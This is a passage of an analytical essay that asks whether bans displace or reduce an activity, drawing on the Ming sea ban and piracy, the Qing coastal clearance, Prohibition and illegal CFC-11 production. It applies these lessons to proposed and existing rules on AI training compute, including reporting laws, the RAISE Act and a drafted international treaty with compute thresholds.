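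A more serious worry is that silk districts may have had more skilled sailors, or more wealth to steal, and either could have attracted pirates whatever the court did about trade. Kung and Ma used soil to test this. Silkworms eat mulberry leaves, which spoil quickly, so producers had to grow the trees nearby, and mulberry does best in loam. Kung and Ma therefore used the share of loamy land in each prefecture to predict whether it would be a silk centre, and then compared attacks using the prediction. Since loam also suits wheat and other staple crops, they allowed for how well each prefecture could grow these and how much grain tax it paid. Allowing for either the tonnage of European ships in Asia or the civil wars that divided Japan from 1467 to 1590 made little difference to the result.

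### What else could explain the violence

The comparison measures how much more attacks rose in the silk centres than elsewhere. It can't give the total number of attacks the crackdown caused, because the year effects absorb any increase that all the prefectures shared. To conclude that the crackdown caused the surge, one has to assume that nothing else made silk districts more attractive to raiders at about the same time.

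Silver is the obvious candidate for another cause, and Kung and Ma had no measure of it. As Japan's mines produced more, its buyers could pay more for Chinese silk. Guns are another candidate, since the Cambridge chapter describes the lords of western Japan as the smugglers' allies and says these lords wanted both trade revenue and Portuguese gunpowder weapons. But the silver trade was flourishing a decade before the raids began, and Japan still had both silver and guns after 1567, when the raids subsided. These changes can help explain why the smugglers were strong enough to fight, but they are less useful for explaining why the fighting started and stopped when it did.

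The date of the crackdown is a greater difficulty. Kung and Ma count strict enforcement from 1550, but the largest operations they describe took place under Zhu Wan in 1548 and 1549, when government forces sank more than 1,200 boats and killed hundreds of smugglers. According to the official history of the Ming, completed under the next dynasty, the court left Zhu's post empty after he died, nobody dared to speak of the sea ban, and pirates were soon ravaging the south-east. On this account, a lapse in enforcement caused the violence.

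Kung and Ma support their dating with a scheme of about 1550 that organised coastal households into groups of ten. If one member traded with the smugglers, all ten households faced execution. But Kung and Ma have no systematic figures for how many people the authorities punished, and their data do not distinguish prefectures that enforced the ban strictly from those that were lax.

The order of events still favours their explanation. After losing Shuangyu, Wang Zhi and his associates still had ships, crews and customers in Japan but no safe place to buy Chinese goods, and raiding became a way to get them. Wang promised that the pirates would stop coming if the government reopened customs offices in Zhejiang and allowed trade with Japan. He stood to gain from that trade, but the location of the attacks is consistent with his claim.

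The punishments also gave smugglers little reason to avoid worse crimes, because a man who already faced death for trading with foreigners risked little more by robbing a town. Some people wanted Zhu Wan to treat certain prisoners as the pirates' captives or as followers acting under duress. He replied, in a memorial quoted in the translated *Biography of Zhu Wan* (2022), that the ban was clear to everybody and that he did not understand the distinction. He had the prisoners executed.

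The Pearl River delta, around Guangzhou, suffered few attacks even though the city had been a trading centre for centuries. Kung and Ma attribute this to the delta's smaller silk output and lower share of town dwellers, but Guangzhou's officials also tolerated foreign trade. If their tolerance helped prevent attacks, that is further evidence that closing the trade caused the raids. Ranking prefectures by how strictly officials enforced the ban would test this claim better than ranking them by silk output.

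The count before 1550 may be low partly because officials who tolerated smugglers had good reason not to report the smugglers' crimes to Beijing. Kung and Ma answer that plunder and murder were hard to miss. Their better defence is Chen's list, which draws on sources outside the court and yields a slightly larger effect.

Violence had occurred without a crackdown, from the Japanese raids that prompted the original ban to Huang Xiaoyang's siege of Guangzhou in 1449. In 1547, the Xie family refused to pay smugglers for their cargo. The smugglers could not sue because the cargo was illegal, so they attacked. A ban can produce this kind of violence even when nobody enforces it, because creditors in an illegal trade cannot use the courts to collect what they are owed.

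Strict enforcement under Yongle had also not led to a wave of raids, since the *Veritable Records* contain nothing from his reign that resembles the raids of the 1550s. Kung and Ma's result therefore concerns a crackdown on a trade that had been growing for decades and that many coastal families depended on. It is a poor guide to what happens when a state enforces a ban from the start, and it is not evidence that lax enforcement causes violence.

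### Why the raids stopped

If closing the trade caused the raids, opening it should have ended them, and Kung and Ma attribute the fall in attacks after 1567 to the opening. Governor Xu Fuyuan believed that merchants turned to piracy when the market was closed and went back to trade when it opened. Events on the northern frontier support this view. The Mongol ruler Altan Khan raided northern China year after year in the middle of the sixteenth century, and Nakajima describes these raids as an attempt to expand trade. In 1571 the court recognised him as a tributary and allowed him to trade along the Great Wall, and his large raids stopped.

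Lim argues in *From Haijin to Kaihai* that the court opened trade in 1567 after a gradual search for a way to end the pirate crisis and permit some private trade. She disputes the usual view that the court gave in to the demands of coastal people. She gives their pressure less weight and says the court accepted the reality on the coast on its own terms. This implies that the court opened trade once it was satisfied about security, so the decline of piracy helped cause the opening.

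The chronology gives Lim considerable support. The general Qi Jiguang won major victories over the raiders in Fujian in 1563 and 1564, and Nakajima dates the creation of Haicheng county to 1565. The court licensed voyages from Yuegang only after that, and it still did not license voyages to Japan. If it had simply been surrendering to the smugglers, it would probably have licensed the Japan route too, since that was the one they most wanted.

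Kung and Ma's main estimates treat the years from 1550 to 1567 as a single period, so they cannot distinguish a fall in attacks in 1564 from one in 1567. When Kung and Ma compare the prefectures year by year, the gap in attacks between the silk centres and the other prefectures closes at the end of the 1560s, which fits the date of legalisation. They call the decline sudden, but Nakajima calls it gradual.

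*Cutting Dwarf Pirates Down to Size*, a chapter on amphibious warfare in the period, attributes the decline in piracy to a combination of better tactics and organisation in China, the restoration of political order in Japan, and the end of the ban. Order in Japan came too late to explain the decline in the 1560s. Toyotomi Hideyoshi issued his ordinance against piracy in 1588 and finished unifying the country in 1590. His measures may help explain why the raids did not return.

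It is also unclear how far piracy ended. In *Peripheral No More*, a student's survey of Western scholarship on the crisis, Correa (2026) reports the historian Boyi Chen's argument that the ban could not have caused the crisis, because lifting it did not end the problem. Chen's evidence includes Spanish complaints about armed smugglers and requests for Ming help in removing them. The inference is weak, because a ban could have driven merchants to form armed bands that then outlasted it. But Chen's evidence is still useful, because Kung and Ma counted attacks only on the Chinese coast, and part of the decline in their figures may reflect violence that moved abroad. In 1574, for example, the pirate Lin Feng, under pressure from Ming forces, took his fleet to the Philippines and attacked Manila.

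Force and legal trade probably had different effects. When the government used force without offering a legal alternative, it scattered the smugglers in 1548 and pushed the raiders south a decade later. The coast became quiet for decades only after the government had both defeated the raiders in Fujian and offered trading licences. The Ming record does not show what licences would have achieved without those victories.

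### The Qing coastal clearance, 1661–1683

Zhu Wan's admirers could say that the Ming never enforced the ban hard enough or long enough for it to work. The next dynasty, the Qing, went much further. It took Beijing in 1644 but could not control the south-eastern coast, where Zheng Chenggong still fought in the name of the Ming. He held the area around Xiamen in southern Fujian and financed his army partly by trading with Japan and Southeast Asia.

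The Qing prohibited private voyages in 1656. In 1661 they ordered the coastal population, above all in Fujian, Guangdong and Zhejiang, to move inland, usually by at least 30 li (about 15 kilometres). Soldiers burned the empty villages and guarded a new boundary with walls, ditches and watchtowers. Anyone who crossed it could be put to death. The government relaxed the policy in some places at the end of the 1660s, tightened it again in Fujian during a later war, and ended it after the Zheng family surrendered in 1683.

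The clearance seems to have prevented a great deal of sea trade. Fewer than 30 Chinese ships reached the Japanese port of Nagasaki in 1684, before merchants could respond to the change of policy, and more than 190 came in 1688. The comparison is rough, because the end of the war would have increased trade in any case, but it suggests that a sufficiently ruthless government could suppress much of this trade.

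The trade that survived largely benefited the Qing's enemy, the Zheng family. Zheng took Taiwan from the Dutch in 1662, and his family went on trading from there after he died that year. Yu Yonghe, who travelled in Taiwan in 1697, wrote that mainland merchants had paid heavy bribes to coastal guards and sent their goods secretly to the Zhengs at Xiamen. He said that foreign buyers of Chinese goods had to rely on the Zhengs, who kept the profits of overseas trade to themselves. Yu was writing after the event and probably exaggerated their monopoly, but it is plausible that by removing small traders, the Qing left more of the market to the organisation best able to bribe or fight its way through.

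Coastal people lost their homes, fields, fisheries and salt pans under the policy, and many died. In Xin'an county, which included present-day Hong Kong, soldiers drove out about 16,000 people, of whom only 1,648 are said to have returned when the government relaxed the order there in 1669. The Qing admiral Shi Lang defeated the Zhengs in 1683 by destroying their fleet near the Penghu islands, between Fujian and Taiwan; the clearance alone had not defeated them. The following year, with no enemy left at sea, the Kangxi emperor legalised private overseas trade.

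Zheng's forces existed before the clearance, so the episode cannot show whether strict enforcement turns merchants into pirates. It does weaken the idea that the Ming could easily have made the ban effective with a little more resolve, because the Qing emptied the coast and still needed a naval victory.

### How much of premise 2 is true

The ban turned an established trade into smuggling by making it illegal, and the loss of lawful routes pushed merchants in southern Fujian towards unlawful ones. But the ban does not explain well how much smuggling there was, because it was in force for the whole period, while smuggling rose after the state withdrew its fleets and again when Japan had silver to sell.

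There is strong evidence that lax enforcement allowed smuggling to grow. But lax enforcement alone produced little trade with Japan for most of a century, because the trade also needed a profitable cargo.

Strict enforcement probably made the illegal trade much more violent in the 1550s. Kung and Ma's comparison is the best evidence for this, and doubts about when the crackdown began and what ended the raids are not enough to overturn the conclusion. The finding applies to a government that had let a lucrative trade grow for decades and then tried to close it without offering traders a lawful way to continue.

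Premise 2 is therefore too simple. The ban was one of several causes, and the piracy depended on neglect, rising profits and sudden suppression, in that order.

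## When a ban moves an activity and when it reduces it

Premise 3 is that bans with enforcement gaps generally displace an activity more than they reduce it. Nobody counted the illegal voyages on the Ming coast, but better figures exist for other bans, including those on alcohol in the United States and on an industrial gas that damages the ozone layer. The amount of displacement varied so much that asking what made it large or small in each case is more useful than asking whether the premise holds in general.

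### Displacement, deterrence and diffusion

A banned activity can move in four ways. In displacement by place, it moves elsewhere, as when Ming troops secured Zhejiang in the 1550s and the raiders went south to Fujian. In displacement by actor, different people take it over, as the Zheng family did when the Qing clearance removed smaller traders. In displacement by method, people carry on in a way that is harder to detect, like the crews who hid foreign goods under the day's catch. In displacement by time, people act before the ban begins or wait until enforcement weakens.

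Deterrence means that people give the activity up instead of moving it. Sometimes the activity also falls in places that the enforcers never visited, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. This may happen because offenders overestimate how far an operation extends, or decide that going elsewhere is too much trouble. If the raid on Shuangyu had persuaded merchants in Guangdong to stay in port, that would have been an example.

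All of these can happen at once, so we can conclude little from a fall in activity at the policed spot alone. A better measure is leakage (L), the share of the earlier activity that continues unlawfully under the ban. Premise 3 then amounts to the claim that L is generally above 0.5. L leaves out displacement to countries without the ban, where the activity is lawful, so anyone adding up the ban's effects has to count it separately.

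### The evader's choice

Whether someone evades a ban depends on what evasion is worth compared with the best lawful alternative. Let V be the value of the activity to that person, c the extra cost of hiding it, p the chance that the authorities catch the evader, F the penalty, and A the value of the best lawful alternative. A person who cares only about the average result will break the law if

V − c − pF > A

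Suppose a banned activity is worth 100 to someone, evading the ban costs 30, and there is a 20% chance of being caught and fined 200. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 200 = 40, so evasion is worth 100 − 30 − 40 = 30. If the ban leaves no legal alternative, the person gains by evading it. If the government offers a licence worth 60, the same person does better by obeying.

The licence also reduces how much policing the government needs. With A = 0, this person keeps evading until p reaches 0.35, but with A = 60 they stop once p is just over 0.05. A government that catches one smuggler in ten could therefore enforce the licence but not the outright ban.

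A government could try a heavier penalty, but a bankrupt smuggler can't pay a larger fine, and one who already faces execution has little more to lose. Evaders can also reduce their chance of punishment by spending more on hiding or bribes.

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, build that last point into a model of a whole market. Producers choose how much to spend on avoiding detection and also bear the cost of working without courts to enforce their contracts. Competition passes these costs on to buyers as higher prices. The effect on consumption depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent.

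If the elasticity, e, is the same at every price and the ban multiplies the price by R, then L = 1/Rᵉ. This gives the following values.

| Elasticity of demand | L if the price doubles | L if the price quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Becker and his co-authors put the price elasticity of demand for illegal drugs at about one-half, though they warn that the data are poor and the estimates vary widely. At that elasticity, premise 3 is true of any drug ban that raises the price less than fourfold.

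If the elasticity of demand is one-half, a ban that quadrupled the price would halve consumption, but buyers would spend twice as much as before. In a competitive market, sellers spend that money producing, smuggling and hiding the goods, so the illegal industry uses more resources while shipping less. Becker and colleagues conclude that, at this elasticity, the American war on drugs makes economic sense only if drug use does harm worth more than twice its value to the users.

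In the model, a ban can also shift an activity to different actors. Most lawful brewers and distillers left the business under Prohibition, and suppliers who were better at evading or bribing the police replaced them. The newcomers were presumably less efficient at making alcohol, since otherwise they would have dominated the trade when it was legal. A ban favors firms that can avoid detection and enforce their own agreements, with violence if necessary.

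A lawful alternative can take that advantage away. Suppose lawful production costs 20 a unit and enforcement raises the cost of underground production to 90. If the government permits production but charges a tax of 69, lawful producers can sell at 89 and undercut the smugglers. Consumption stays about as low as under the ban, and the government has few people to punish. This result depends on the government keeping up its threat against underground producers, and on illegality itself not deterring many buyers. The approach is also no use to a government that wants the activity to stop altogether, because there would be no lawful production to license.

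### From leakage to harm

Governments usually ban an activity because of the harm it does, but harm may not fall in proportion to volume. If each unlawful unit does k times the harm of a lawful one, total harm under the ban is L × k times what it was before, so the ban reduces harm only when L × k is below 1.

If a ban stops 70 per cent of an activity, the share that continues, L, is 0.3. The effect on total harm then depends on k, the harm per unit of the remaining activity relative to before the ban. Total harm falls by 40 per cent if k = 2 (0.3 × 2 = 0.6), but rises by 20 per cent if k = 4 (0.3 × 4 = 1.2). Secrecy can raise k by removing safeguards, and the people who carry on may be more reckless than those who obey. But k can also be below 1, for instance if evaders have to work on a smaller scale.

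Under a licence, the lawful activity that continues also does some harm. Suppose 60 per cent of the activity continues under conditions that halve the harm per unit, and L falls to 0.1 because most would-be evaders prefer the licence. With k = 4, total harm is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.7 of the original level. This is lower than the 1.2 under the ban, even though the licence permits most of the activity.

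These sums work when harm grows with volume. Each tonne of an ozone-depleting gas does about the same damage, so halving emissions roughly halves the damage. Other harms come from a single success. Once one group has released a dangerous virus, the number of other groups that stopped trying matters much less. AI could do harm in both ways. Fraud grows with the number of people using a model to commit it, but one sufficiently dangerous model might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

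Suppose 100 groups each have a 5 per cent chance of such a success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99 per cent. A ban with L = 0.3 leaves 30 groups, and if k = 2, each has a 10 per cent chance. L × k is 0.6, as in the earlier example, but the chance of at least one success falls only to 1 − 0.90³⁰, or 96 per cent.

The test fails here because L × k measures the change in the expected number of successes, which falls from five to three, but a single success is enough to do the damage. The test works when each group is very unlikely to succeed. If each of the 100 groups had one chance in 100,000 of succeeding, and each of the 30 hidden groups had two, the total risk would fall from about 0.1 per cent to 0.06 per cent.

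A ban may still delay the first success, even when success is likely. If groups keep trying, the ban multiplies their rate of success by L × k, so when L × k is 0.6, the average wait for the first success is about 1.7 times as long. All this assumes the groups are equal. If one group accounts for most of the risk, the result depends mainly on whether the ban stops that group, and L could be tiny while the danger stayed the same.

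### Police operations and the streets around them

Criminologists have studied displacement mostly by looking at police operations in small areas. *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) found 44 suitable evaluations, 16 of which had enough data to compare crime before and after the operation in the policed area, the area around it and a control area.

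Some evaluations allowed several estimates, so the reviewers calculated averages from both the most and the least favourable ones. With the most favourable estimates, crime was about 28 per cent lower in the policed areas than the trend in the control areas implied, and 12 per cent lower in the surrounding areas. With the least favourable, the reductions were 13 per cent and 4 per cent, and the 4 per cent could be due to chance. Crime in the surrounding areas did not rise on average in either calculation, although 39 per cent of the 44 evaluations reported some displacement.

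*Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019), a larger review, supports the same conclusion. It covers 78 tests of operations that concentrated officers on the few places where crime clusters. Sixty-two of the tests found noteworthy reductions in crime. Crime in the surrounding areas was more likely to fall than to rise, though the review cites one recent study that found modest displacement.

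This is good evidence against the idea that crime always moves to nearby areas. It is weaker evidence about displacement over longer distances or to other times and methods, which few researchers have looked for. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which appraises research on development, gives the review by Bowers and colleagues a "low" confidence rating.

Street crime also differs from an illegal trade in that much of it is opportunistic. When the criminologists Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars for a 1984 study, only 43 per cent said they would look for another target if something prevented them from committing an offence. A smuggler with customers waiting and money tied up in cargo has more reason to find another route.

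### Alcohol under Prohibition

National Prohibition, in force in the United States from 1920 to 1933, is a closer match for the sea ban. It outlawed making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, which had millions of customers. Nobody kept records of illegal sales, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated consumption from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. They found that drinking fell at first to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose over the next several years to 60 or 70 per cent.

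If nearly all of this alcohol was illegal, L rose from about 0.3 at the start to between 0.6 and 0.7 later. So Premise 3 was false in Prohibition's early years but true later, probably because suppliers needed time to organise. Someone who studied only the first two years would have concluded that the ban was fairly successful.

Prohibition's effect on drinking in its last years is uncertain. Miron and Zwiebel found that consumption was virtually the same just after repeal as in those years. If the ban had still been cutting drinking by a third, consumption should have jumped after repeal. Either the ban had lost most of its effect, or something else, such as the poverty of the Depression, held drinking down after 1933.

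In a later paper, *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, Miron (1999) concluded that Prohibition had a smaller effect on drinking, only a modest one, and may even have increased it. He suggested three possible explanations: demand was inelastic, the ban made drink more attractive, or bootleggers could evade the law so cheaply that prices rose little. He found some support for the last.

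*Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) used state death rates from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking can cause, to estimate the effects of alcohol bans. It estimated that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis by about 10 to 20 per cent, while bans by individual states had little effect. Displacement could explain the difference, since people in a state with a ban could often get alcohol from a nearby state without one.

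The harm per drink probably rose. *From Prohibition to Regulation* describes people selling adulterated and even poisonous alcohol. With L at 0.65, Prohibition would have reduced the harm from drinking only if k was below about 1.5.

If Prohibition cut cirrhosis by the estimated 10 to 20 per cent, L × k for this disease was between 0.8 and 0.9, which makes k roughly 1.2 to 1.4. That could mean that the liquor was worse for the liver, but it could also mean that heavy drinkers were the least willing to stop. The calculation combines two uncertain estimates. It also leaves out poisonings and gang violence, so Prohibition may have reduced liver disease without reducing total harm.

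### The return of CFC-11

Manufacturers used the gas CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Because it destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere, governments agreed to phase out its production under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty. By 2010 they reported that production had ended. Old foam and cooling equipment still leaked the gas. Scientists nevertheless expected its concentration in the air to fall faster each year, but by 2013 it was falling more slowly.

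Researchers calculated global emissions of the gas from air samples at 13 remote sites, according to NOAA (2021), the American government's ocean and atmosphere agency. For eastern China, they used two stations, in South Korea and Japan, that polluted air from the Chinese mainland reaches. They then used wind data to work out where the gas had come from.

| Period | Global emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | Emissions from eastern China |
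|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2018 (eastern China: 2014–2017) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

In 2018, a team led by Stephen Montzka announced the rise in CFC-11 emissions, according to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

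Meanwhile the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, approached foam manufacturers. Its report *Blowing It* (2018) presents evidence that 18 companies in ten provinces were using CFC-11. Traders told EIA that most of the industry preferred CFC-11 because it was better and cheaper than the alternatives. One supplier quoted in PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* said the illegal producers kept moving to avoid inspections.

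These manufacturers had lawful substitutes, so A was above zero, but many of them broke the law anyway, probably because they saw little risk of punishment. In the earlier example, a licence worth 60 fails if the authorities catch fewer than one evader in twenty. A government that offers a lawful alternative needs less enforcement, but it still needs some.

EIA reported that after the exposure, China found and acted against illegal production, and a plastics industry association launched a campaign to boycott the illegal gas. By 2019 emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. Publicity and enforcement probably caused much of the decline, but emissions of two related chemicals suggest that production in eastern China was already falling in 2017 and 2018, so part of the decline may have begun before the announcement.

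Nobody can calculate L from these figures. Most of the CFC-11 stays in the foam for years, and NOAA estimates that unreported production added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the stock in foam and equipment. The decline in eastern China accounts for only 60 ± 30 per cent of the global decline, and researchers could not identify the other sources because the monitoring network had gaps. The concentration of CFC-11 kept falling throughout, so the evasion slowed the ban's effect but did not reverse it.

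Distant stations could detect the gas because it escapes into the air wherever the factory is. The public announcement still came about five years after the rise began. Damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount of gas released, so this was soon enough to avoid a substantial delay in its recovery. Five years would be far too long if a single successful violation could do the damage.

The monitoring also needs upkeep. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the World Meteorological Organization has warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) covers research on a gap in the treaty, which allows manufacturers to use ozone-depleting chemicals as ingredients for other products. Rising emissions from this use, together with space debris, could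 delay the recovery by up to a decade.

### When displacement is large

Premise 3 is false as a generalisation. Police operations usually moved less crime than they prevented, and under Prohibition L rose from well below 0.5 to above it within a few years. The premise is plausible for bans on a profitable trade whose customers will pay much more rather than go without.

Displacement is likely to be largest when a banned trade has no good lawful substitute and is easy to hide. A trade is usually easy to hide because people can do the work in small units or bribe officials to ignore it. Evaders also benefit if a neighbouring territory permits the activity, and their share of the old market tends to grow as they gain experience. Heavy penalties do little to offset these advantages if the chance of punishment is close to zero.

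The Ming coast before 1547 met nearly all of these conditions. Silk was valuable, fishing boats looked innocent, and garrison officers were complicit. Given the evader's choice, we would expect heavy leakage there, so the sea ban supports premise 3 only for other bans under similar conditions.

The 1567 policy mainly changed A by giving merchants a lawful voyage to Manila that was worth more to many of them than an illegal one to Kyushu. No licence covered Japan, so smuggling there revived when it became more profitable.

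## What a ban on unregistered training compute would forbid

Developers' incentive to evade the ban would depend partly on what they could still do lawfully, which the phrase "a ban on unregistered training compute" does not specify. In its simplest form, the ban would forbid anyone to start a training run above a set compute threshold without first telling the responsible authority. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. The ban would also forbid anyone to keep more than a certain number of AI chips at a site the authority does not know about.

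The effect on large training runs depends on how the authority responds when a developer gives notice. If it only files the notice, developers can train models as large as they like. If it can refuse, they need its permission, and if it refuses every run above some size, the requirement is in effect a ban on those runs. Anyone forecasting hidden training has to specify which of these cases they assume, because developers have little reason to hide from an authority that never refuses.

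### Reporting, licensing, prohibition and export control

A duty to report lets the developer decide whether to train but requires it to tell the government. Failing to report is an offence, but the training itself remains lawful. Under licensing, a developer may not lawfully train above the threshold without permission, which the authority can refuse or grant with conditions. Under an outright prohibition, developers cannot apply for permission.

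An export control on chips restricts who may receive the hardware but not what they train with it. The United States introduced such controls on advanced AI chips for China in October 2022 and revised them a year later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews this history. Under those rules, an American company with 100,000 chips could train anything it liked, and so could a Chinese company using chips it already owned. Chip smuggling is therefore evidence about how well governments control hardware, but only indirect evidence about how many developers would defy a rule on training.

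### What existing law requires

The American federal government had a reporting rule for a little over a year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies hosting clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them if the network connecting the machines was fast enough. A cluster of that size would need about 100,000 H100s, at 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, according to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

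The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, but does not need permission to train the model.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Large developers must adopt and follow a documented framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York has adopted the same compute and revenue thresholds, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

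New York has also come closest to banning unregistered training. Under the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a model above the threshold in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The company must renew the statement every two years. It gives the company's names, offices, main owners and contact people but does not list training runs, so officials would know who trains large models but not what they are training. The governor signed the final amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

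A new company with rich investors and little revenue could train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP without filing a statement. For companies that must file, the state can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties are small compared with the cost of training, which would be about $140 million for 10²⁶ FLOP (about 69 million H100-hours at the chip speed assumed earlier, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour). But a large company has almost nothing to gain by evading the rule, because it can comply by filling in a form and paying a share of the office's costs.

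None of these rules in force in early December 2026 bans training a large model just because the run is unregistered or unapproved.

### American control over releases

A White House executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a voluntary framework. Developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Officials would identify these models by testing their cyber capabilities, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of the development or release of AI models.

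Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, which forced the company to remove them from public access. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. In July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although no single one does.

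Adam Conner, who wrote the article, used the same description on the legal website Lawfare in October. Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration had not published the framework by then and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. The campaign group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

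The legal basis looks weak. A writer for Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully require permits without an existing statute or a new law from Congress. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog called export law a strained fit for the action against Anthropic. Even so, OpenAI limited its launch without waiting for a court ruling, so Conner's description seems fair. But the licensing he describes applies to releases, so a company could still train a model of any size and use it internally without approval.

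### The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues

Scher and colleagues have written the fullest draft of an actual ban. Under their draft, anyone could use up to 10²² FLOP in a training run without telling the authorities. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens would just exceed the lower threshold. Training the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than six times the upper threshold.

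Existing models need a separate rule. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. They had published the parameters of many of these models, and no treaty could take those back. The draft lets people keep using the existing models but forbids training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

To get approval for a run in the middle band, a developer would have to submit its training code and an estimate of the compute, and give officials supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and officials could pause the run if the model began to show worrying abilities.

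A second set of rules covers the chips. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility, or declare and monitor the facility where it already was. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, such as running existing models, but would need approval to move them. The coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards.

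The limit of 16 enforces the upper threshold better than the lower one. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could perform 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. They assume a less precise number format than the earlier examples did, which roughly doubles the chips' speed. The owner of a lawful, unmonitored cluster could therefore complete an unapproved run in just over a week, but a forbidden run would take years.

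The draft also restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on better AI chips, and on ways of spreading a training run across many unmonitored sites. Applied work in fields such as medicine would remain lawful.

The United States and China would govern the agreement through a council in which each had a veto. They would also have to deal with countries that did not join. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both cases would be displacement by place, because development would continue in countries where the rules were not enforced.

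To prevent this, members would generally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement. If a state still tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers or destroy them with military force. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. Force would be hardest to use against a nuclear-armed state, so the plan depends heavily on persuading such states to join. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

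### Why a fixed threshold drifts

A threshold limits how much arithmetic a developer may do, but better training methods get more out of the same arithmetic. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After t years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore do work that originally needed

10²⁴ × 3ᵗ FLOP.

This reaches 10²⁵ FLOP when 3ᵗ = 10, so t = log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 years. To keep capability constant, the authority would have to cut both the threshold and the limit on unmonitored chips by a factor of three each year.

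| Years after the start | Original compute that 10²⁴ FLOP now replaces | Threshold needed to keep capability constant | Chip limit needed (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 0.07 |

After about two and a half years, one H100 could do what 16 did at the start. After a little over four years, the prohibition would have to cover training runs as small as 10²² FLOP, which the draft leaves entirely unrestricted. Scher and colleagues accept that on this trend ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think it would be wrong to monitor those computers even if it were possible.

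Existing laws use thresholds to pick out the largest models, so those thresholds have to rise over time, unlike a threshold meant to cap capability, which has to fall. Ansari reports that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. He cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically.

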